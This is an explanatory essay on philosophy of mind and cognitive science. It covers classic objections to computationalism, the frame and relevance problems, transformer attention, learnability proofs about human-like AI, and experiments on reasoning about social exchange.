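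Goodale and Mascarenhas would say that none of this explains why minds are *always* systematic, which was the original challenge. Suppose every speaker of a tiny language can say exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A list of the four would reproduce what they can say, but would not explain why nobody can say only three. But reliable behaviour is enough for anyone who wants to build a capable machine, and for them the failed chains are a bigger worry than the missing explanation.

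### Dreyfus on skill

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought it had misunderstood skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people learn to drive. A beginner follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine, and usually can't state any rule that would work. Dreyfus added that every rule needs judgement about when to apply it. If that judgement came from further rules, those rules would need judgement too, and so on for ever. He concluded that skill cannot consist of following rules.

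To support the premise about experts, the brothers had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at a rate of about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he can hardly have been working through the moves deliberately. But people can follow rules without being aware of them. English speakers end "cats" with an *s* sound and "dogs" with a *z* sound, following a rule few of them could state.

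Fodor and Pylyshyn accept the regress. They cite Lewis Carroll's story in which a tortoise refuses to draw a conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule that permits it, then demands a rule for using that rule, and so on without end. They conclude that some of a machine's steps must be wired in, and a designer can wire in the whole program. Their theory requires only the symbols to be explicit. The regress therefore refutes the claim that *every* rule is written down, but Fodor and Pylyshyn never made that claim.

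Studies of everyday reasoning give Dreyfus some support. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people answered questions whose difficulty varied with seemingly arbitrary details. For example, they found "north of" harder to reason about when it related a painting and a person than when it related distant places such as cities, although the same rule covers both. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), people took "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to mean that they would get no money otherwise, but they did not take "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" to mean that the pizza was there only if they were hungry. Some language models missed this difference because they followed the logician's definition of "if" perfectly, which made them more rule-bound than the people in this experiment. Someone who thinks the mind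 follows rules can attribute some of the unevenness in people's reasoning to limited memory and attention, but their reading of the pizza sentence isn't a lapse, and a theory of thought has to account for it.

If Dreyfus is right, nobody will build general intelligence by writing down what experts know, though a machine that learned from practice could still become skilled. He was somewhat more hopeful about neural networks, but doubted they would generalise as people do unless they had human needs and something like a human body.

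### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes and passes back the shapes that the book prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. The argument he built on this example runs:

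1. A program deals with symbols only by their form.
2. Thoughts have meaning.
3. Manipulating forms is not enough to produce meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce thought.

Computationalists generally accept the first two premises, so the argument depends on the third. Many of them reply that Searle is only the processor, and that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this shows only that *he* wouldn't. If memorising the book created a second mind that understood Chinese, he might have no access to its thoughts, so his report that he doesn't understand Chinese is weak evidence that nothing in him does.

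Fodor gave a better reply in a commentary published with Searle's paper. He agreed that a program by itself is not enough, and held that symbols get their meaning from causal connections with the world. A robot's symbol for dogs might mean *dog* because dogs trigger it when the robot's cameras pick them up. Searle had anticipated this and imagined himself inside the robot, where the camera's signals reach him as more slips of paper that mean nothing to him. Fodor objected that a causal connection that runs through a man shuffling papers is the wrong kind. Nobody has said exactly what the right kind is, so the dispute continues. On Fodor's view, thinking could still be computation, as long as the symbols are properly connected to things in the world.

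The argument also applies to neural networks. Searle later replaced the room with a gymnasium full of people who each do the job of one unit and understand no more Chinese than he did.

If Searle is right, a machine could lack understanding and still do everything a person can do at work. His Chinese room example assumes perfect performance, so the argument is about whether such a machine has a mind and gives no reason to expect it to be worse at translation, science or deception.

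### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used a theorem in logic to argue that no computer could even simulate human thought. Take any consistent system *F* of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that covers basic arithmetic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* cannot prove *G*". If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts *G*, and *F* would be inconsistent. A consistent *F* therefore cannot prove *G*, and since this is what *G* states, *G* is true. The argument about minds then runs:

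1. Suppose a computer could simulate a mathematician. Then some system *F* proves exactly what she can prove.
2. *F* is consistent, so it cannot prove its own *G*.
3. She can see that *G* is true.
4. So she can prove something that *F* cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified the third premise as the weak point. The mathematician can see that *if F* is consistent, *G* is true, but *F* can prove that too. To establish *G* itself, she must know that *F* is consistent. But *F* is a complete account of her own mathematical reasoning, perhaps billions of lines long, and she might not recognise it, let alone know that it is consistent.

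The second premise is also doubtful. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and did not notice that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Penrose replied that mathematicians correct such errors, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle. But someone would still have to know that this idealised body of mathematics matched a particular *F*, and that *F* was consistent. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the mind surpasses every machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve.

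This objection would have the most sweeping consequences if it were right, because no digital computer, however trained, could match the whole range of human mathematical insight. Penrose suspects that the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate, in which case engineers would need hardware that uses it too. Even if the objection is right, for any particular theorem, some machine could prove it. For example, a system with one more axiom than *F* can prove the *G* that *F* cannot. A computer might also outperform every living mathematician in practice.

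### Van Gelder and the steam engine

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder asked what thinking could be if it isn't computation, and based his answer on a device that controls steam engines. A cotton mill needs its flywheel to turn at a steady speed while the load and the steam pressure vary. A computer could do this by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to move the throttle valve, and moving it. James Watt's 18th-century governor does it without calculation. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve, and when the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

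If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, the arms move according to

d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

where ω is the engine's speed, *n* depends on the gearing, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* depends on friction. The three terms stand for the outward swing, the pull of gravity and the drag at the hinges. At a steady speed with the arms raised, the equation reduces to cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). With arms half a metre long, a spindle that turns 50 times a minute holds them about 44° from the vertical, and one that turns 60 times a minute holds them at about 60°.

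Van Gelder's first premise is that the governor controls the engine without representing its speed or computing anything. The arms and the engine affect each other continuously, with no separate steps of measuring and deciding. His second premise is that brains, bodies and their surroundings may affect one another in the same way. If so, equations like the governor's would describe thinking better than any program.

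William Bechtel disputed the first premise in 1998. The angle of the arms varies with the speed, and the valve uses that angle to correct the speed, so the angle does represent the speed, though not symbolically. The second premise has a more serious difficulty. The governor can respond only to the engine it is attached to, whereas people plan next summer's holiday and wonder what would have happened if they had taken another job. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry", because there is nothing present for the thinker to interact with. Van Gelder's account is plausible for walking, reaching and keeping time, but much less so for planning.

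If he is right, engineers should put more effort into machines that have bodies and interact with the world continuously and with good timing, and less into machines that stop to calculate. They could still use ordinary computers, which can solve the governor's equation as accurately as anyone needs.

### Modules without rules, and rules without modules

Watt's governor is also highly specialised. It regulates the speed of one engine, works whenever the engine runs, and responds quickly, yet it follows no explicit rules. A mind could contain hundreds of such devices. Defenders of massive modularity can therefore give up rules and symbols but keep their evolved modules, because they define modules by function.

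A mind could also compute without being modular. Turing's child machine would be a program with very few parts, and Fodor thought that the mind's central systems use a language of thought but are not modules. Evidence that the mind uses symbols therefore does not show that it has separate modules for different subjects. The existence of specialised brain regions also does not show that those regions work by following rules.

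The two questions are not completely independent, however. If van Gelder is right that the governor's arms represent nothing, the governor has no information to use, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is informationally encapsulated. People who reject representation can still believe in evolved specialists, but not in Fodor modules.

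## How a limited mind finds what is relevant

A person who learns a new fact cannot compare it with everything else she believes, yet almost any of those beliefs might be relevant. Carruthers was confident that the mind computes, so he inferred from this difficulty that each part of it works with a small share of what the person knows, as a module does. Fodor instead concluded that reasoning is not computation of any kind that cognitive scientists understand, because he was confident that good reasoning can depend on everything a person knows.

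### The tractability argument for modules

A mental process is tractable if a person can carry it out with the time, energy and other resources she has. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Carruthers's argument runs:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. All of its computations must be tractable.
3. A system can compute tractably only if it has no access to some of the information held elsewhere in the mind.
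4. So the mind consists entirely of systems with limited access of this kind.
5. So the mind is probably massively modular.

Suppose a detective has 100 simple beliefs about a case, any of which could be false, and some rules that connect them, such as "if the butler was at home, the dog barked". She wants to know whether all the rules can be true at once. One method is to try every combination of true and false for the 100 beliefs. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. If she retrieves only 20 of the beliefs, there are about a million combinations, and the same computer would finish in about a thousandth of a second.

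Programs often solve puzzles of this sort with thousands of statements by working out what each guess rules out, which is better than trying every case. Whether some method is fast in every case depends on whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. The figure of 40 trillion years applies only to trying every case, but most methods do take longer as the number of beliefs grows.

Samuels's reply concerns the third step. The detective saves time because she consults only 20 beliefs, and she would save as much with any other 20, so none of the 100 has to be permanently unavailable to her. A system can therefore stay tractable by limiting how much it consults, even if it is not encapsulated and could consult any of its beliefs. Carruthers, in *On Fodor’s Problem*, warns that a processor that had to use all of a person's beliefs, or even a large part of them, would face an unmanageable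 number of combinations. He is right (with 50 beliefs, the detective's method already takes 13 days), but a processor could have access to every belief and still use only a few.

The last step is weak too. A system can lack access to some information without being a module in any interesting sense. Fodor's central systems have no access to the early stages of vision, so they meet the condition in the fourth step, yet they are his main example of a nonmodular system.

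Encapsulation does not guarantee speed either. If a Fodor module could consult only the detective's 100 beliefs, trying every case would still take 40 trillion years. In *How Is Perception Tractable?*, Brooke-Wilson (2023) makes a similar point about perception, which Fodor thought was fast partly because it ignores most of what we know. Brooke-Wilson argues that perception faces much deeper computational problems than access to information, and that these may make the computation needed for access irrelevant. If so, encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability, and defenders of modules need other evidence for encapsulation, in perception as well as in thought.

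Samuels's reply doesn't explain how the detective picks the right 20 beliefs. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 beliefs from 100, so she can't compare them all.

### The frame problem

The artificial intelligence researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met this difficulty in 1969, when they were trying to describe actions in logic. A program cannot deduce that a box stays where it is when someone paints it red, unless a programmer adds a statement that painting things does not move them. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, a programmer might need nearly 100,000 such statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians later found compact ways to state that everything stays the same unless an action changes it.

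Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, how to know which beliefs to reconsider when something happens. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes while it is still working through irrelevant ones, such as whether moving the wagon would change the colour of the walls. A third robot has instructions to ignore irrelevant consequences, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing the thousands of things to ignore.

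Fodor doubted that a rule like "assume nothing else has changed" could solve the broader problem, because the rule works only if the list of facts is sensible. He invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his refrigerator is running. He could change a fact about every particle in the universe by switching the refrigerator on. People don't keep track of fridgeons, but it is hard to state a general rule that excludes them and keeps everything that matters.

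### Fodor's argument from simplicity

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor went further and argued that symbol processing could not account for some features of thought even if time were no object. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor’s Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reconstruct the argument from his example of a trip to Chicago. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail there, but not a plan to drive. In a simplified form, the argument runs:

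1. How much a belief complicates a plan or a theory affects what people think.
2. If thinking is symbol processing, this effect must depend on the form of the mental sentence that expresses the belief.
3. The sentence has the same form in every context, so it should complicate every plan by the same amount.
4. It doesn't.
5. So thinking is not just symbol processing.

Ludwig and Schneider reply that Fodor's own definitions make one of his premises false. The third step seems doubtful either way, as simple arithmetic shows. Adding 5 to 32 requires no carrying, but adding 5 to 37 does. The numeral 5 has the same form in both sums, yet an adding machine that responds only to form gets both right because it responds to the form of both numerals. Similarly, a program could compare "no wind tomorrow" with each step of a plan and count the steps that would fail.

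A plan for a trip is short, but if the context is everything a person believes, the program has to go through all of it each time. The objection in principle then becomes an objection about how much computation is needed. *Yes, it does*, a critique of Fodor's book, treats these as two problems, one about global properties such as simplicity and the other about relevance. The relevance problem is harder to answer.

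In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker objects that Fodor attacked the idea that the mind has the architecture of a Turing machine, whereas Pinker had claimed only that it computes. A Turing machine reads one symbol at a time, while a brain has billions of neurons working at once. Working in parallel helps with some tasks much more than others. A hundred billion processors could compare a new fact with a hundred billion beliefs in the time one comparison takes. But if they divided up the detective's 2¹⁰⁰ cases and each checked a billion a second, they would still need about 400 years.

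### Rules of thumb, retrieval and broadcasting

People may find what is relevant by using heuristics instead of searching thoroughly. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort. For example, a doctor can consider the most common causes of a cough first and stop when one fits.

Fodor objected that choosing the right heuristic for a situation means judging what is relevant to it, which is the problem heuristics were meant to solve. The objection is fair for new situations, but a familiar one can trigger the habit directly, without any choice. A mind that worked this way would make mistakes in unusual cases, as people do.

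Another way to avoid a long search is to retrieve memories by their content. A reader looking for leeks in a cookery book uses the index, and an index twice as long takes hardly any more time to use. Memory may work in a similar way if part of a pattern brings back the rest. When the woman in the earlier example heard that the garage was waiting for parts, "garage" could have reminded her of cars, and so of her neighbours' missing car. But no such association would have led Darwin's contemporaries from the age of the Sun to the atomic nucleus.

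A 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak shows the power and limits of retrieval. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. One answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army among several roads. Many failed to use the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help, and then most of them found the answer. The story was available to their reasoning about medicine all along, as we would expect from Samuels's distinction. But the result counts against the idea that ordinary thought responds to everything a person knows.

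Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, describes a mind with many specialists and a shared workspace that broadcasts its contents to all of them. In 2005 Baars and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan offered it as an answer to the frame problem. The specialists all check at once whether the latest broadcast concerns their own subjects, and they compete to supply the next one. As in Barrett's comparison with enzymes, no central process has to look through everything. Carruthers accepts the idea of a broadcast but adds that language combines what different specialists produce, a role that Baars did not give it.

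The workspace may explain how the news about the garage reaches whatever part of the mind keeps track of cars. It does not explain how anybody judges the simplicity of a whole set of beliefs, since each specialist responds only to what concerns it. The competition also needs a common scale of importance. Carruthers suggests that people judge explanations with the principles they already use to interpret conversation and decide whether to believe what others tell them. These principles could help someone choose between two rival stories, but they would apply only to the few sentences in her mind at the time, so they would give only a rough estimate of how well each story fits the rest of her beliefs.

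### Attention in a transformer

The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, has a mechanism called attention that weighs every item in a text against the others. *Towards Trustable Language Models* (2024) traces attention to machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded each sentence, whatever its length, as a fixed-length list of numbers. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let such a network refer back to the original words and give more weight to the relevant ones.

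A transformer divides its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query represents roughly what that position needs, the key what it has to offer, and the value the information it will pass on. To update position *i*, the network compares its query with the key at every position *j* and turns the results into weights:

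*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

Here *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all the positions *m* that position *i* can use. In most LLMs, these are position *i* itself and the positions before it. The weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the values. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 before the exponentials, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so even the third token, which matches badly, has some influence. The network does this many times in parallel in each layer.

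For *n* tokens this takes at most *n*² comparisons each time. That is 10,000 for a text of 100 tokens and a trillion for a text of a million, which is a lot of computation but far less than 2ⁿ. A transformer therefore seems to be a counterexample to the third step of Carruthers's argument, because any earlier item in its context (the text it is working on) can affect how it processes a later one, and the computation is still tractable. Fodor called this openness isotropy and doubted that anyone knew how to build a machine that had it.

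But such a machine may need more than what is in its context. Facts from its training affect its answers through the strengths of its connections, but anything in a library or a company's files has no effect until a search brings it into the context. The search then has to solve the problem of relevance. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests how LLMs deal with the frame problem by restating it as a written prompt. Somebody has already chosen the few facts in a prompt, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can tell which of those facts matter, not that it could have found them among millions.

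Global properties are also harder to capture than relevance. A weighted average of the items in a text does not measure how simple a theory is. Later layers can combine the results of earlier ones, but *Lost in Transmission* (2025) attributes LLMs' failures at global reasoning to limits on how much information attention can carry between positions. A model can avoid some of these limits by writing out its intermediate steps, because each step is added to the context and the next step can use it. Attention is therefore a good answer to the worry that no machine could take everything in its context into account, but only a partial answer to Fodor's argument about simplicity.

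### Is human-like thought too hard to learn?

A transformer learns from examples which items to weigh heavily. Learning human-like cognition in this way is intractable, according to a proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has flawless examples of situations paired with what people might do in them, and who may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She wants a program of limited length that chooses a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

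Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

*A*(*s*) is what the program does in situation *s*, *B*ₛ is the set of things a person might do there, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. If one behaviour in four is suitable, choosing at random would succeed 25% of the time, and the program has to do a little better than that.

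The proof works by contradiction. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. She could then use it to solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. She is given a set of examples and a guarantee that either some short, efficient program fits them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and she has to find out which. She could run her learning method on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program beat guessing, a perfect program must exist. But in 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

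Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that resembles human cognition only in undemanding tests. They add that modelling one ability at a time would not help, because fitting the parts together would be intractable. If that were true, it would rule out building a human-like mind from separately made modules.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out a gap in the proof. Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour, which is highly structured. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern, so a method might work on human behaviour and fail on them. If the method has to work on every pattern, the theorem shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known for decades. Guerzhoy notes that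 the same proof would imply that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although networks have done so since 2012.

To repair the proof, somebody would need to define human behaviour mathematically and show that no built-in bias makes it learnable. Built-in biases can make learning easier. For example, networks designed to look for local patterns learn especially well from photographs. Finding some human behaviour that is unlearnable would not be enough. If people encrypt messages with a secret key, nobody can learn to predict the results without the key, but we learn nothing interesting about thought from this.

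Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, and with it the claim about joining separate abilities, which depends on the proof. He acknowledges that he has not shown that human-like cognition *is* learnable. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that arguments of this kind rely on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. He also argues that if no physical process could tractably produce creatures with language, their appearance on Earth was an almost unbelievable accident. That is some reason for optimism, but evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so its success does not tell us how much data or computing an engineer would need.

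### Experiments on relevance

Carruthers's argument would look stronger if reasoning had its own version of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Experimenters could test for one by teaching people a fact about one subject, then giving them a problem about another subject that requires that fact. If people could recite the fact and knew it was relevant but still could not use it, some part of their reasoning would lack access to it. If a hint always enabled them to use it, as it usually did with the fortress story, they would only have failed to retrieve it.

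Researchers can control all the information a machine stores. They could give an AI system a problem that depends on one fact, word that fact so that it shares no obvious terms with the problem, and hide it among a thousand others, then a million, then a billion. If the system kept finding the fact and the computation it needed grew slowly, a mind could find what is relevant without dividing its knowledge among closed modules. If the system succeeded only when engineers split the information by subject and gave each part to a specialist, Carruthers's argument would at least hold for that kind of machine.

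Testing Fodor's claim about simplicity requires a different experiment, in which people learn a theory and, over several weeks, thousands of other facts. Thirty of those facts count slightly against the theory, but nothing prompts people to recall them together. Someone who judged the theory against all her beliefs should gradually lose confidence in it, while someone who consulted a few memories at a time would lose almost none. If people stayed confident until they saw the thirty facts in a list, the mind would not be keeping track of the simplicity of everything it believes, and cognitive scientists would not have to explain how it could.

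## Whether reasoning has dedicated mechanisms

Reasoning seems the ability least suited to specialised mechanisms, because people can reason about anything they can think about. Cosmides and Tooby chose to study it for that reason. If even reasoning consisted of specialised procedures, such procedures would probably be common in the rest of the mind too. *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2015) reviews 25 years of experiments on this kind of reasoning. In a social exchange, one person provides a benefit on condition that the other does something in return, and a cheat takes the benefit without meeting the condition.

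Some evolutionary psychologists claim that people have an evolved mechanism for reasoning about social exchange, part of which detects cheats. This mechanism would not be a module in Fodor's sense, because it can't be encapsulated. To recognise a cheat, it has to use whatever the person knows about what counts as a benefit and who intended what.

### The four-card problem

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. In one of Cosmides and Tooby's versions, a doctor says that if a person has Ebbinghaus disease, that person will be forgetful. He may be wrong. Four cards stand for four patients, and each card shows on one side whether the patient has the disease and on the other whether the patient is forgetful. The visible sides read:

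- has Ebbinghaus disease
- does not have Ebbinghaus disease
- is forgetful
- is not forgetful

Participants have to say which cards they would need to turn over to find out whether any patient breaks the rule.

Only a patient who has the disease and is not forgetful would break the doctor's rule, so the right answer is the "has the disease" card and the "is not forgetful" card. The "is forgetful" card is useless, because the doctor never said that healthy people have good memories. Only 26% of 111 students answered correctly. Most people choose the disease card alone, or that card and "is forgetful". When a rule describes the world, usually between 5% and 30% of people answer correctly, and students who have just finished a logic course do no better.

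In another version, parents tell their teenagers that anyone who borrows the car has to fill the tank. The cards read "borrowed car", "did not borrow car", "filled up tank with gas" and "did not fill up tank with gas". The logic is the same as before, but 76% of participants correctly chose the "borrowed car" and "did not fill up tank with gas" cards.

Familiarity does not explain the difference. Cosmides tested unfamiliar rules, such as one that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. More than 70% of people answered correctly when a story presented the rule as a condition for getting a benefit, but fewer than 25% did when it was presented as a description of what people happen to do.

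People also do not seem to be applying logic that they fail to apply elsewhere. Suppose someone offers, "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $50." Logically, this rule is broken only if a person hands over the watch and gets no money. But when participants looked for violations of rules that put the condition before the benefit, about 70% checked the people who had taken the benefit and those who had not met the condition, which is logically wrong but catches cheats. In a 1992 experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug, the rule was that an employee who gets a pension must have worked for the firm for over 10 years. People who imagined being the employer checked employees with pensions and employees with short service. Those who imagined being an employee checked long-serving workers and workers without pensions, although the rule as worded does not promise anybody a pension.

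### Hunters in Ecuador and three-year-olds in Britain

In *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002) gave the task to 21 Shiwiar, who live by hunting, fishing and gardening in a remote part of the Ecuadorian Amazon. They replaced the writing with photographs behind small doors and showed one card at a time. One rule was that anybody who brought back a basket of fish could use a motorboat. The Shiwiar chose each of the two cards that could reveal a cheat 81% to 86% of the time, while Harvard students had chosen such cards 75% to 92% of the time.

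The Shiwiar look less like Harvard students on a stricter measure, the share who picked exactly the right two cards. Only 48% did so for the motorboat rule, 33% for a rule about who may eat an aphrodisiac nut, and 14% for a descriptive rule linking green butterflies to red flowers. The researchers attribute the extra choices to curiosity, since the Shiwiar also wanted to see cards that might reveal generosity. This is plausible for people who had never taken a test. But the gap between 33% and 14% is seven people against three, and the Shiwiar were probably less interested in exceptions to a rule about butterflies than in cheating.

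Young children show a similar pattern. In studies by Paul Harris and María Núñez, a mother tells her daughter to wear an apron if she rides her bicycle, and children have to pick the picture in which the girl is being naughty. British three-year-olds chose correctly 72% to 83% of the time. With descriptive rules, three- and four-year-olds picked the violation only 40% of the time.

These results make it unlikely that the skill comes from schooling or from life in a market economy. They do not show that it is innate, because children everywhere grow up among people who share, trade favours and complain about unfairness, and three-year-olds have heard many conditional rules from their parents. Similar behaviour in two places may also come from different mechanisms. *From computers to cultivation* (Louise Barrett, Pollet and Stulp, 2014) cites a simulation of a small circuit in the lobster's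 nervous system, in which more than 400,000 different arrangements produced virtually the same rhythm.

### Rules about permission

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a broader mechanism in 1985. They suggested that people who meet many rules about permission form a schema, a general pattern for reasoning about them. It has four parts:

1. If the action is to be taken, the precondition must be satisfied.
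2. If the action is not to be taken, the precondition need not be satisfied.
3. If the precondition is satisfied, the action may be taken.
4. If the precondition is not satisfied, the action must not be taken.

The first part of the schema directs attention to people who act, and the fourth to people who have not met the precondition, so participants choose the right two cards. On this account, a general learner builds the schema from experience, and catching cheats is only one use of it. Cheng and Holyoak supported this account with a rule that had almost no content: anyone who takes action A must first satisfy precondition P. About 60% of participants solved this version, compared with about 20% for an ordinary rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides could answer that people usually need permission for things they want, so participants may have assumed that action A was a benefit.

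To separate the two theories, Cosmides and Tooby wrote permission rules that did or did not involve a benefit. In both, the elders of a community require adolescents to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle, either when they go out at night, which is a benefit, or when they take out the rubbish, which is not. Both rules fit Cheng and Holyoak's schema equally well, but 80% of people answered correctly for the first and 44% for the second. Another experiment kept the rule the same and changed only the story. Participants got 68% right when the person who might break the rule had a motive to cheat, and 27% right when she was well-meaning but careless.

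These differences are too large to be explained by a schema that treats all permissions alike. They also count against Fodor's explanation that people did well on the cheating problems because they accepted the rule and looked for offenders, whereas in the disease problem they had to ask whether the rule was true. Cummins (1996), in *Evidence for the Innateness of Deontic Reasoning*, likewise draws the basic distinction between rules about what people may or should do and descriptions of how things are. But performance varied in the volcanic rock and carelessness experiments even though every rule was a rule of conduct that participants were told to take as given. Even so, 44% on an odd rule about rubbish is better than people usually manage with descriptions. People may have some general skill with rules of conduct as well as a specific ability to detect cheats.

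### Relevance without cheating

In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued instead that people choose cards in the selection task without reasoning through it at all. In their account, people understand the rule as they would any remark, and choose the cards that bear on whichever consequences come to mind easily and seem worth knowing. "If a person has the disease, that person will be forgetful" brings to mind sick, forgetful people, so participants check for the disease and for forgetfulness. A rule about borrowing a car brings to mind the teenager who returns it with an empty tank. If they are right, an experimenter should be able to improve performance on any subject by making exceptions to the rule easy to think of and important.

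They tested this with a story about a machine that prints cards. The machine is supposed to print an E on the back of every card that has a 6 on the front, but it has been printing an A on some of them. A man repairs it and says that if a card has a 6 on the front, it has an E on the back. Participants now had a good reason to look for a 6 with an A behind it, and more than half correctly chose the 6 and the A. Far fewer chose correctly when the story left out the fault and allowed many different letters. The story involved no benefit or bargain, so good performance on the task does not require a mechanism for social exchange. According to the science writer Carl Zimmer, Sperber thinks the selection task cannot support such strong claims about human reasoning.

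Cosmides and Tooby reply that relevance does not explain the finer pattern of results. They point to precaution rules, such as "if you work with toxic gases, wear a gas mask", on which people do about as well as on cheating problems. In experiments by Laurence Fiddick, people detected deliberate and accidental violations of precaution rules equally well, but did worse on exchange rules when the violation was accidental. Cosmides and Tooby had predicted this, because forgetting a mask is as dangerous as leaving it at home on purpose, whereas an honest mistake does not reveal a cheat. Sperber could explain the result too, since people care more about accidental poisoning than about accidental failures to repay. But his account predicts it only with added assumptions about what people care about, and a mechanism for spotting cheats might be one of the reasons they care.

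### Patient R.M.

If one mechanism handles both exchange and precautions, damage to it should impair both. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, tested this with R.M., a man who had a bicycle accident at 25. The accident damaged the front of his brain just above the eyes and the tips of both temporal lobes, and it cut off the main input to both amygdalae, which are important for emotion and social judgement. His intelligence was about average. The researchers gave him 18 exchange problems and 23 precaution problems with the same logical form and almost the same average length. They also tested two patients with overlapping damage, R.B. and B.G.

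| Percentage correct | Precaution rules | Exchange rules |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70.0 | 38.9 |
| R.B. | 85 | 83 |
| B.G. | 100 | 100 |
| People without brain damage (average) | 71.0 | 69.8 |

R.M. did as well as healthy people on precaution problems and much worse on exchange problems. His gap of 31 percentage points was about 2.6 standard deviations larger than the average gap in the comparison group. Healthy people found the exchange problems no harder than the precaution problems, and the ones R.M. got wrong were not the ones they found hardest. His family said that he did not realise when people took advantage of him. Neither a single schema for permissions nor a general skill at judging relevance easily explains his scores, unless something else about exchange problems gave him trouble.

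According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jesse Prinz objected that problems with social exchange come with other social impairments. R.M. fits this description. On stories in which somebody unintentionally says something awkward or insulting, he agreed with healthy people 80% of the time, compared with 100% for both other patients. He also had more trouble than they did recognising words for mental states, such as "know" and "imagine", but no trouble recognising words for parts of the body. People need to judge intentions to tell a cheat from someone who made a mistake, so a general difficulty with understanding other minds could have lowered his scores on exchange without affecting his scores on precautions.

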